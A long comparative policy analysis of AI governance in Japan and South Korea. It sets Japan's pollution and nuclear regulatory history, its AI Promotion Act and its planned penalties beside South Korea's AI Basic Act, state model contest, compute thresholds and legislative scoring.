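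Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because governments replaced their strategies between studies. But Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that the choice of document matters even within a year or two. They placed the United States by its 2025 AI Action Plan, and say the country's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put it somewhere else. One of their two summary measures roughly subtracts growth language from ethics language, so it can't distinguish a government that writes a lot about both from one that barely mentions either. Their groups are more trustworthy than that measure in this respect because they are based on all eight themes.

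Other researchers doubt that each country has to fit in only one group. In a 2026 study by Singh, Dua and Shehu, as summarised by George Mason University, Spain belongs to both a Latin American and a European cluster, and Sweden clusters with the EU on one topic and with Finland on another.

The broadest recent studies found fewer differences between national strategies. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared 25 countries and concluded that a pro-innovation approach, with the state as facilitator, still dominates. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 strategies and found support for AI research in 71, a commitment to ethical use in 68, and the goal of becoming an AI leader in 59. Because so many governments share the ambition to lead, it is very weak evidence of whether a state is developmental.

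Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, examined what governments were building as well as what they wrote. He argued that leaders who perceive a sharper AI rivalry invest more in the state's capacity to raise resources, direct industry, coordinate and gather information. He found such investment in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, despite their different positions in the world. His findings are evidence against treating Singapore or the United States as hands-off. But all four countries he chose had expanded their capacity, so the comparison cannot show what happens where leaders perceive no rivalry.

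### From a strategy to a law

A strategy is decent evidence of what a government wants to be seen doing. Tran cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who treat strategies as performative, meaning that the stories in them about the future help bring about particular versions of AI. The Berlin institute HIIG describes many strategies as grandiose and vague, but likewise notes that they shape later policy and often come with large sums of money.

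Djeffal and colleagues warned that their scores might reflect how governments picture themselves. They gave the example of the United States, whose strategy presents it as the main champion of a market-oriented approach, while its actual governance of AI might look very different.

The gap between aims and policy tools is especially wide for binding rules. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 68 endorsed ethical AI, but fewer than 30 focused on legislation or regulation. Azin and Zandhessami (2025) report a similar mismatch between ethical aims and regulatory tools in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, though they do not say clearly how many strategies they studied. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, a 2025 taxonomy of AI regulation, rightly classes national strategies as soft law, since they impose no legal duties that a company could breach.

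National AI strategies have not predicted policy well. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) rated 34 strategies on six attributes. They rated the United States high on all six and singled it out for its concern with the dangers of AI, while they found that China, India and Japan focused on AI's promise. They rated China's strategy low on ethics, bias, transparency and trust in algorithms, yet China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms. In January 2025 the new American administration revoked the executive order that had directed federal work on AI safety. Denford and colleagues had also called the plans "heavily aspirational," and that description was a better guide to policy than their ratings.

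The European Union is a cleaner test because the same law, the AI Act, applies in all its member states. Antoine and Chalmers nevertheless found members in each of their four groups of strategies, with Germany in one, Italy in another, Greece in the third and Finland in the last. Djeffal and colleagues scored the EU's own strategy at only 0.51 as regulatory, well below Indonesia's 0.90, yet the Commission proposed the AI Act the year after that strategy.

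The scores predict binding rules better for Japan, South Korea and China. Japan has the lowest regulatory score of the three, and its 2025 AI statute has no penalties for companies, while South Korea and China now have binding rules. This is encouraging, but it covers only three countries, and the same scores are misleading for the EU.

Papyshev and Yarime had grouped Japan with South Korea, and Singapore with India, but the countries' rules turned out not to match those groups. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Japan, Singapore and India all lack a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's approach differs from Japan's and Singapore's as much as either of theirs differs from the EU's.

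The same mapping found that the only bills outside the EU that would combine binding duties to evaluate models, assess systemic risks and report incidents came from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. It does not settle whether governments regulate more ambitiously when they have a smaller AI industry to protect.

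## Japan: from industrial pollution and nuclear power to the AI Promotion Act

Johnson drew on Japan for his view that a developmental state notices harm late but then deals with it effectively. Two industries the Japanese government favoured, chemicals and nuclear power, later caused disasters. Their history gives some idea of how long the delay can last and what ends it.

### Minamata and the 1970 pollution laws

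In Minamata, a town in south-western Japan, the chemical company Chisso used a mercury catalyst to make acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics. The process also produced methylmercury, which the factory discharged in its waste water. The methylmercury built up in fish and shellfish, and people who ate them suffered damage to the brain and nerves. On 1 May 1956 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, reported an outbreak of an unknown nervous disease to the local health office. That report marks the official discovery of Minamata disease.

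Researchers at Kumamoto University suspected contaminated seafood before the end of the year, and in July 1959 they identified organic mercury as the cause. An advisory council reported the same cause to the health minister that November but did not name Chisso as the source. Hayato Ikeda, the minister in charge of MITI, objected in cabinet that it was too early to blame the company, and the health ministry disbanded the group that had investigated the disease. By then, Hosokawa had fed a cat waste water from the acetaldehyde plant, and the cat had developed the same symptoms. Chisso kept the result secret, and its acetaldehyde output peaked in 1960.

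The government accepted the cause only on 26 September 1968, twelve years after the discovery. Meanwhile, a second company, Showa Denko, had poisoned people in Niigata in the same way. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde with mercury four months before this admission, as the industry moved to petrochemical methods, so the admission barely affected chemical production. The authorities have since recognised about 3,000 people as victims in the two areas.

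MITI had enough power to act sooner. Parliament passed two water quality laws in 1958, and in 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the national government liable for failing to use them against Chisso by the end of 1959. The ministry did try informal direction in October 1959, when it told Chisso to stop discharging waste into the Minamata River and to speed up construction of a treatment plant. Chisso complied and finished the plant in December, but the plant could not remove dissolved methylmercury, so people remained at risk. This counts against the prediction that states with strong control over firms will constrain them quickly, since MITI had both formal and informal means of controlling Chisso.

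Policy changed abruptly in 1970. In a short session that November and December, later known as the Pollution Diet, parliament passed 14 new or amended pollution laws. It deleted a clause from the 1967 basic law on pollution that had required environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development, which came close to declaring that the state's goal had changed. Under the 1958 rules, a factory broke the law only if it ignored an official order to improve. The new water law made exceeding the discharge limit an offence in itself. The government set up an Environment Agency in 1971.

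The rules also reached industries that were still growing. In 1978 Japan limited new cars to 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, roughly the standard that the US Congress had adopted in 1970 and then postponed. Japanese carmakers had first won a two-year delay, but they met the limit. This is good evidence for Johnson's claim that a developmental state is effective once it changes course.

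Johnson's framework is less helpful in explaining why the course changed. Victims of four pollution disasters, including both mercury poisonings, had sued the companies between 1967 and 1969. Opposition politicians had won control of large cities, and Tokyo adopted a pollution ordinance in 1969 that was stricter than national law. The governing party had reason to fear losing urban seats. Courts and elections, which Johnson thought a developmental state had to keep at a distance from economic policy, brought about much of the change.

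### Nuclear power before and after Fukushima

The government built up nuclear power with the same combination of promotion and supervision. Until 2001, MITI both promoted nuclear power and regulated commercial reactors. Its successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), also promoted nuclear power, while the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated commercial reactors from inside the ministry. The 2010 energy plan aimed for nuclear power to supply about half of Japan's electricity by 2030.

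On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, TEPCO. The commission found that the safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency had also failed to pass on American precautions against a total loss of power. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

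In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over. It does not report to a ministry that promotes nuclear power, and since 2013 it has applied new standards to old reactors as well as new ones. No reactor in Japan ran between September 2013 and August 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors in service before the accident had restarted. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new standards.

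The independent nuclear authority has outlasted the change in national goal that led to its creation. In 2012 the cabinet wanted to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but its successor dropped that aim within months, and the 2025 energy plan again promotes reactors. If strict rules depended on the national goal, as Johnson's sequence implies, they should have weakened by now, but they have weakened only in part. A 2023 law gave METI the power to decide how long a reactor may operate, while the authority still decides whether it is safe.

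In both histories, the government shielded industry until a public shock led to strict rules, but a shock does not always have that result. In 1999 an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. Parliament passed an emergency preparedness law and the government reorganised nuclear regulation, but it put the new safety agency inside METI, where regulation stayed until after a much larger accident.

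The same sequence occurs outside developmental states. Most countries tighten safety rules after disasters, and the US Atomic Energy Commission also both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, 38 years before Japan did, and no meltdown prompted the change. That one comparison favours Johnson's suspicion that regulatory states move sooner. Minamata and Fukushima are well known because they went badly, so they can't establish how often Japanese ministries supervised a favoured industry safely.

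### What Japan spends on AI

AI is now one of the industries Japan wants to have. In November 2024 the government promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. METI's budget for fiscal 2026 includes about ¥1.23 trillion for both, nearly four times the previous year's figure. This includes ¥387.3 billion for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and AI that controls robots and machines.

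Chips have received the most government money. Rapidus was founded in 2022 to mass-produce advanced chips in Japan by 2027, and the government expects to have given it about ¥2.9 trillion by the end of fiscal 2027. The government has also promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for two plants in Kumamoto built by a subsidiary of Taiwan's TSMC.

The state often supports AI models by subsidising or providing computing. METI's GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, subsidises the computing companies use to train models, and its first recipients included the start-ups Sakana AI and ABEJA. The state also runs ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer that opened in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues report that it has 6,128 Nvidia H200 processors and a peak speed of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a larger plan to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years for a new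 company led by SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which would build a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

These programmes are developmental, but no agency has MITI's old role. METI has most of the money, the communications and science ministries run their own AI programmes, and a headquarters under the prime minister writes the plan. None of them controls technology imports as MITI did.

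### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. In a briefing, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the Cabinet Office (内閣府) justified the Act by saying that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that much of the public was anxious about the technology. The office wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

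Most of the Act organises the government. Article 3 of the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), makes the international competitiveness of Japan's AI industry a basic principle. Article 12 commits the state to expanding shared computing facilities and data sets. Later articles create the headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every other minister belongs to, and require a basic plan for AI, approved by the cabinet. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025.

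The Act's only firm duty on companies is in Article 7, which requires anyone who develops or provides AI products, or uses AI in business, to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Article 13 requires it to publish guidelines that follow international norms. The Act sets no fines or other penalties.

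Prabhakar and colleagues include public disclosure among the Act's tools, but no clause explicitly empowers the government to name companies. To do so, it would have to rely on Article 16, which allows it to provide information and to "take other necessary measures". That phrase is broad enough to cover naming, but a company could dispute this reading because the wording is vague.

### Can guidance bind without penalties?

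Article 16 looks a lot like administrative guidance written into a statute, but officials no longer have MITI's control of foreign currency and licences to enforce it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 also requires officials to treat compliance with guidance as voluntary and forbids them to disadvantage anyone for refusing. The Supreme Court had already held in 1985 that a local government could not keep withholding a building permit to enforce its guidance after the applicant had clearly refused to follow it. METI would face the same objection if it cancelled a developer's computing grant because the company had ignored safety advice, unless the grant's terms had included the safety condition from the beginning.

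Guidance can still work on a domestic developer that hopes for future subsidies, or on a company that cares about its reputation. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and X restricted the feature. Governments that could impose penalties were also pressing X at the time, so the episode is weak evidence that Japanese guidance is effective.

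There is better evidence for the opposing view, that companies can decline to cooperate and the duty in Article 7 is therefore voluntary in practice, whatever its wording. In October 2026 the government set up a seven-person working group to review the Act. The news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that the group admitted some companies, which it did not identify, had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16.

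One member also objected that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened, according to an earlier report on the members' discussions, 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). That assumption leaves it unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm is only likely. Another member pointed out that industry-specific laws apply near the point of use, so nothing covers a model while its developer is still building and testing it.

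### The turn towards penalties in 2026

In June 2026, sooner than it had planned, the government published a draft revision of its six-month-old basic plan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the revision to rapid technical progress and the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft still relied on cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers.

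Officials began considering penalties in the autumn. The working group first met on 28 October. By 11 November officials had proposed legal duties backed by orders, and by 18 November they had circulated an outline. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. The government wants to finalise the bill early and then submit it to parliament, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Japan reached the draft-bill stage within a month of the working group's first meeting, without a domestic disaster to prompt it, whereas the process took 14 years after the discovery at Minamata.

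The working group found a strong need for legislation only where AI systems above some level of capability pose specific severe risks. These risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with less capable systems and all other risks.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) that providers would have to make their models refuse questions about methods of cyberattack or making biological weapons. Providers would also have to report serious incidents and prevent a model from breaking into another company's servers.

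Enforcement would still begin with something close to guidance. If the government found a provider's safeguards inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government would issue an order, and it could seek a penalty only if the provider disobeyed that order. The working group preferred these "indirect" penalties to punishing unsafe development or use directly. In this respect the proposal resembles the water rules of 1958 more than those of 1970, since a company could release a model with poor safeguards and escape punishment by correcting the fault when told to.

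*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the proposed maximum fine at ¥100 million, about $628,000, with up to a year in prison for individuals. It also lists on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name companies that disobey, which would settle the doubt about Article 16. Faisal expects the bill to go to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027. The fine is tiny for the largest developers. European Union law, by contrast, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as the working group's comparison noted. A lawful order, an inspection or bad publicity would probably worry OpenAI more than the fine.

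### Which Japanese developers would the rules cover?

In a report carried by Tuoi Tre News, Jiji Press said the draft was apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The working group wanted the law to cover foreign services with a certain number of users in Japan. It has not yet set a capability threshold, so it is not known whether any Japanese company will exceed it. That makes it hard to say how far the government is prepared to restrain its own industry.

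The most likely candidates are three companies that the working group consulted on 11 November: the telecoms group NTT, Sakana AI, and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary. Preferred Networks would join them if the trillion-parameter project succeeds. Companies that only build another developer's model into their own services would probably not have to meet the full duties.

The thresholds in foreign laws give a rough idea of how close Japanese developers might come. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations, while California's law applies from 10²⁶. A common estimate of training compute is

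operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text on which the developer trains the model. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If this one used 50 billion, it would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would fall below both.

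Japan has enough public computing to reach the European figure of 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of its peak speed, ABCI 3.0 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a single developer using the whole machine would reach 10²⁵ in roughly 46 days and 10²⁶ in about 15 months. A member of the working group doubted that compute was the right measure, because developers will need less of it for the same capability, and suggested measuring what models can do.

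Some of the companies the state supports have had a say in the rules. ABEJA's chief executive sits on the working group, as does a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. This is close to what Evans meant by embeddedness. SB Intuitions asked the government to require only necessary reporting and to protect trade secrets. It also warned that rules that didn't cover foreign providers would unfairly burden Japanese ones. Google opposed any duties that would apply before a model's release, while Anthropic supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. The outline protects trade secrets and covers foreign services, so the domestic industry got much of what it wanted.

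The government is loosening other rules at the same time. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* describes a council that is looking for regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles and expects to make recommendations around May 2027. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that more than 16,000 laws and rules are under review. A government can tighten safety duties for a few powerful models while removing obstacles for everyone who wants to use them.

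### Japan's scores

| Item | To end of 2022 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 2 | 2 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 1 | 2 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 1 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 1 |
| **Developmental score** | **5** | **6** |
| Arm's-length regulators | 1 | 1 |
| General rules in place of guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 1 | 2 |
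| Judicial review | 1 | 1 |
| **Regulatory score** | **4** | **5** |

Japan's 2019 AI strategy aimed to be training 250,000 people a year to apply AI by 2025, and this dated target earns Japan full marks for goals in 2022. Japan gets only 1 point for money because the large subsidies of that period went to chips for cars and cameras, and support for AI was much smaller. Its score for discipline stays at 1 because public grants carry conditions, but there is no clear case of the government cutting off funding to an AI company that failed to meet them.

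Japan has independent competition, privacy and nuclear authorities, as a regulatory state would, but ministers still regulate telecoms and finance. Courts hear challenges to officials but usually reject them, though the Minamata ruling was an exception. Japan's score for competition enforcement rises because the Fair Trade Commission fined three electricity companies about ¥101 billion in 2023 for agreeing not to compete, after an investigation that began in 2021. The government had promoted these companies' reactors for decades.

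Japan, Johnson's model for the developmental state, thus scores only one point more developmental than regulatory in both periods. A more generous score for independent regulators would produce a tie. The narrow margin fits the shift Johnson noticed in the 1970s, but it contrasts with Djeffal and colleagues' coding of Japan's strategy as strongly entrepreneurial and weakly regulatory.

Japan's constraint score is 2, both on paper and in operation, because the AI Promotion Act is a statute without usable penalties. The Act covers domestic developers, but it addresses harms in general, such as crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and sets no specific duties for severe risks. Japan fits the usual prediction, since it was developmental in 2022 and has no binding rules for its AI developers. But the evidence is weak, because Japan's orientation was nearly balanced between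 developmental and regulatory, and it had few domestic developers for such rules to restrain.

If parliament passes the bill as outlined, the paper score will rise to 3, and the operating score will follow once the government can issue orders. The prediction would then fail, though how badly depends on which developers meet the law's threshold. If the law in practice covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and other foreign companies, that would suggest Japan regulates readily when the burden falls on foreign companies. The law would be a much stronger counterexample if it also covered a model that the government had paid SoftBank and Preferred Networks to build.

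## South Korea: industrial promotion and frontier safety duties in one law

South Korea's parliament adopted penalties for AI developers in December 2024, while Japan is still drafting its own. Parliament included them in the AI Basic Act, which also supports the AI industry, and made the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry was also running a contest to choose domestic AI models for state support.

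### Chips and a contest for domestic models

The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In October 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 advanced processors (GPUs). In November 2026 the technology news site ZDNet Korea reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, still expected them to arrive on schedule. The state's role is smaller than it would appear from the total, because only about 50,000 are for the government's own programme. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver are due to get the rest.

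The state is also spending directly. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Lee (2026) lists a new fund of 763.2 billion won (about $503 million) for companies in AI, chips, displays and other technologies. The science ministry's 2026 plan for strategic technologies adds 8.6 trillion won for research, much of it outside AI.

The contest is smaller but more clearly developmental, because officials choose the firms. In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams to build large general-purpose models and set them a target of 95 percent of the performance of the best foreign models. It has since added one team and dropped three:

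| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ministry picks LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI | 5 |
| January 2026 | Ministry drops Naver Cloud and NC AI | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Motif Technologies joins through an additional call | 4 |
| August 2026 | Ministry drops Motif | 3 |

Naver runs the country's most popular search engine, so its removal was a surprise. The ministry decided that Naver's model was not independent enough, because it reused a trained component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

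In the August round, teams could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that the gaps between first and last place were only 4, 2.4 and 5 points respectively. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors for the second half of the year, which would cost about 40 billion won ($26 million) to rent. Motif can apply to other state programmes but gets no special help.

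The contest resembles the discipline that Amsden described in Korea's older industries, where firms had to export in return for cheap credit. Here the reward is computing, and even a company as large as Naver can lose it. But foreign buyers decided whether a firm met its export target, and in principle every firm could succeed, whereas this contest has a fixed number of places and eliminates someone however well the teams do. According to *독파모 2차 평가를 보고* (이, 2026), Motif's model had the highest score of any Korean model on an international index of AI capability. The ministry acknowledged its technical strength but rated it lower on usability. Officials therefore withdrew support from Motif because it ranked last on their own criteria, which is weaker evidence of discipline than withdrawing support from a firm that had plainly failed.

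### High-impact and high-performance AI

Lee reports that, according to lawmakers, 80 to 90 percent of the AI Basic Act promotes the industry. The rest mainly requires companies to disclose and label generative AI, and sets duties for two other categories of AI with confusingly similar names.

The Act defines *high-impact AI* by its use in listed areas, which include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigation, hiring, lending and school assessment. The ministry also considers how severe the harm could be and how far a person controls the decision, so not every system used in these areas qualifies. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo contrasts software that corrects spelling in job applications with software that ranks the applicants. The ranking software in effect decides whom the company rejects, even if a manager signs the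 decision.

Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The ministry interprets the category narrowly. When the Act took effect, officials said no domestic service qualified as high-impact, though highly automated cars might in future, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

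*High-performance AI* is the category that concerns frontier developers, and it depends mainly on the system itself. Under Article 32, a developer must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report what it has done to the science minister. A presidential decree, which fills in the details of the Act, applies these duties only to a system that meets three conditions at once:

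- its training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it risks broad and serious harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The last two conditions give the ministry a lot of discretion. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, cites estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Yet Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Either officials did not accept such estimates, or they thought the models failed one of the other conditions.

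If a developer breaches Article 32, the ministry first orders it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it disobeys. The maximum fine in Japan's draft is about thirty times as large.

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines will start no earlier than late January 2027. Companies still have to comply with the duties during this period, but according to Park, the ministry will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

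### Could Article 32 apply to a Korean model?

SK Telecom's contest entry, A.X K2, is a good model to check because it is so large. It has 688 billion parameters, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so the model would reach the threshold at

10²⁶ / (6 × 6.88 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 24 trillion. SK Telecom used roughly 10 trillion to train the previous version, A.X K1.

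This calculation makes the threshold look closer than it is, because it assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion at a time, so its training took about

6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

a fiftieth of the threshold. If A.X K2 uses the same share of its parameters, it would need about 380 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Park also concludes that no Korean model reaches the threshold.

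The state also provides too little computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations in a typical training run. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 of them would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months and would need three and a half years to reach 10²⁶. Teams can add their own processors, but they would need several thousand more to reach it in six months.

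The government's ambitions could change this. In July 2026 President Lee Jae-myung told ministers to prepare for losing access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, after the United States restricted its export. Bae replied that each contest team had 753 B200s and that about 10,000 might be enough to match Mythos, as 서 (2026) reports in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 B200s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months. In August the ministry said it was discussing a new kind of support for top-level domestic models, as 안 (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*.

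If the government pays for such a model, it will have to decide whether to apply Article 32 to a developer it has spent years supporting. Until then, the article is poor evidence that the government is willing to restrain domestic firms. Parliament did, however, legislate on severe risks before a disaster, whereas Japan acted on mercury only after one.

Korean firms must follow the Act's rules on disclosing and labelling generative AI. These rules are evidence that the state will regulate companies such as Naver and Kakao, but they address deception rather than severe risks from powerful models.

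### The ministry's two roles

The science ministry supervises the developers it promotes. Park explains that responsibility for AI policy went to the second vice-minister's office, the part of the ministry that grew out of a telecoms regulator. The second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, also announced the results of the August contest round. Developers therefore depend on the ministry for computing, and the same ministry would investigate and fine them. MITI once also promoted and supervised nuclear power.

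South Korea's separate AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has no regulatory powers. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea that it cannot approve or stop a model's release. It also has no guaranteed access to new models, since companies do not open them to testing just because it asks.

The institute did test the models in the state contest. Companies had strong reasons to join the programme, so this is some evidence that state support can give a government leverage over safety. However, none of the three scoring categories was specifically for safety, and there is no sign that a team would have lost its processors because of a bad test result.

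### Did industrial policy weaken the law?

Korean critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. In a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance in December 2025, 98 percent of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. One lawmaker had already proposed a bill for a three-year delay, but it did not win support in committee. The survey is better evidence that start-ups were confused than that compliance is expensive, because the ministry had not yet published its final guidelines. It also has little bearing on Article 32, which no start-up in the country is likely to trigger.

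Civil society groups object that the penalties are too weak and that the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. According to ZDNet Korea, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said at a seminar in November that a bank that screens loans with its own software might argue that it provides loans rather than AI and so has no duties under the Act. Kang wanted the wording changed to prevent this.

The best support for the claim that developmental habits weakened the law is Park's account of how the ministry wrote and then interpreted it. The ministry wanted the Act to declare a principle of "allow first, regulate later." In 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle, and parliament eventually did. Officials hinted to Park that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they accepted regulation to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

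After the Act passed, the ministry used the decree and guidelines to narrow the Act's scope instead of asking parliament to amend it. Johnson wanted statutes to leave officials this kind of discretion. Park gives the example of a company that buys hiring software. The ministry's guidelines treat the company as the "user" whom the developer must protect, and they generally do not protect the job applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the company would have duties designed to protect the applicant.

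But Park finds that the ministry changed little when it turned to frontier models, and he describes its safety guidelines as rigorous. Article 32 drew partly on a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The ministry may therefore have copied this high threshold rather than chosen it to spare Korean companies. American firms also lobbied on the Act, and Park reports that Seoul considered their views carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes. Since rules for frontier developers would fall mainly on American companies, a desire to avoid conflict with Washington could explain why the rules are light just as well as industrial policy does.

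Park has a stake in the argument. In 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU, and he sits on the presidential AI council, which has called for the Act to be amended. His evidence that the ministry narrowed the rules for high-impact AI is still strong because it rests on published texts, but his account of officials' motives is harder to check.

The government defends the Act as a starting point. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that it had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, and that its aim was to let people use AI with trust. 정 (2026), in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI*, argues more broadly for "safe acceleration", saying that South Korea cannot risk slowing down while it is chasing the United States and China, but that safety testing may itself become a basis of competition. This argument supports building testing capacity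 now, but it does not justify a fine of only $20,000 for a developer that ignores an order.

### Amendments and principles in 2026

Within months, lawmakers began trying to revise the Act, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. The most important bill for frontier developers came from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Depending on how the government used it, this power could cover a domestic model that Article 32 cannot, one trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

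Other bills would extend or narrow the law's duties. One from the governing Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. Another would remove the labelling duty where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours. A third, from the left-wing Progressive Party, would add worker management to the high-impact areas.

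The presidential AI council adopted four principles for future legislation on 6 November. By then lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. As 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, the principles are to:

- amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones;
- fill the gap in defence and national security, which the Act does not cover;
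- make regulation more predictable for companies;
- respond quickly to harmful effects of AI.

The third principle favours clarifying existing duties over adding new ones. The fourth allows fast legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot handle. Together, they make new duties for frontier developers less likely until a danger is apparent, which resembles the late but effective action Johnson describes. Kim Sung-won's bill would act earlier, but it comes from the opposition.

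The council is more specific about industrial goals. It approved one task force to test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and Korean chips, and another to plan how to obtain a trillion tokens of training data. The group it set up to prepare for superintelligence has until June 2027 to identify ten additions to the national AI plan.

### South Korea's scores

| Item | To end of 2022 | 2025–26 |
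|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 2 | 2 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 2 | 2 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 2 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 2 |
| **Developmental score** | **6** | **8** |
| Arm's-length regulators | 1 | 1 |
| General rules in place of guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 2 | 2 |
| Judicial review | 2 | 2 |
| **Regulatory score** | **6** | **6** |

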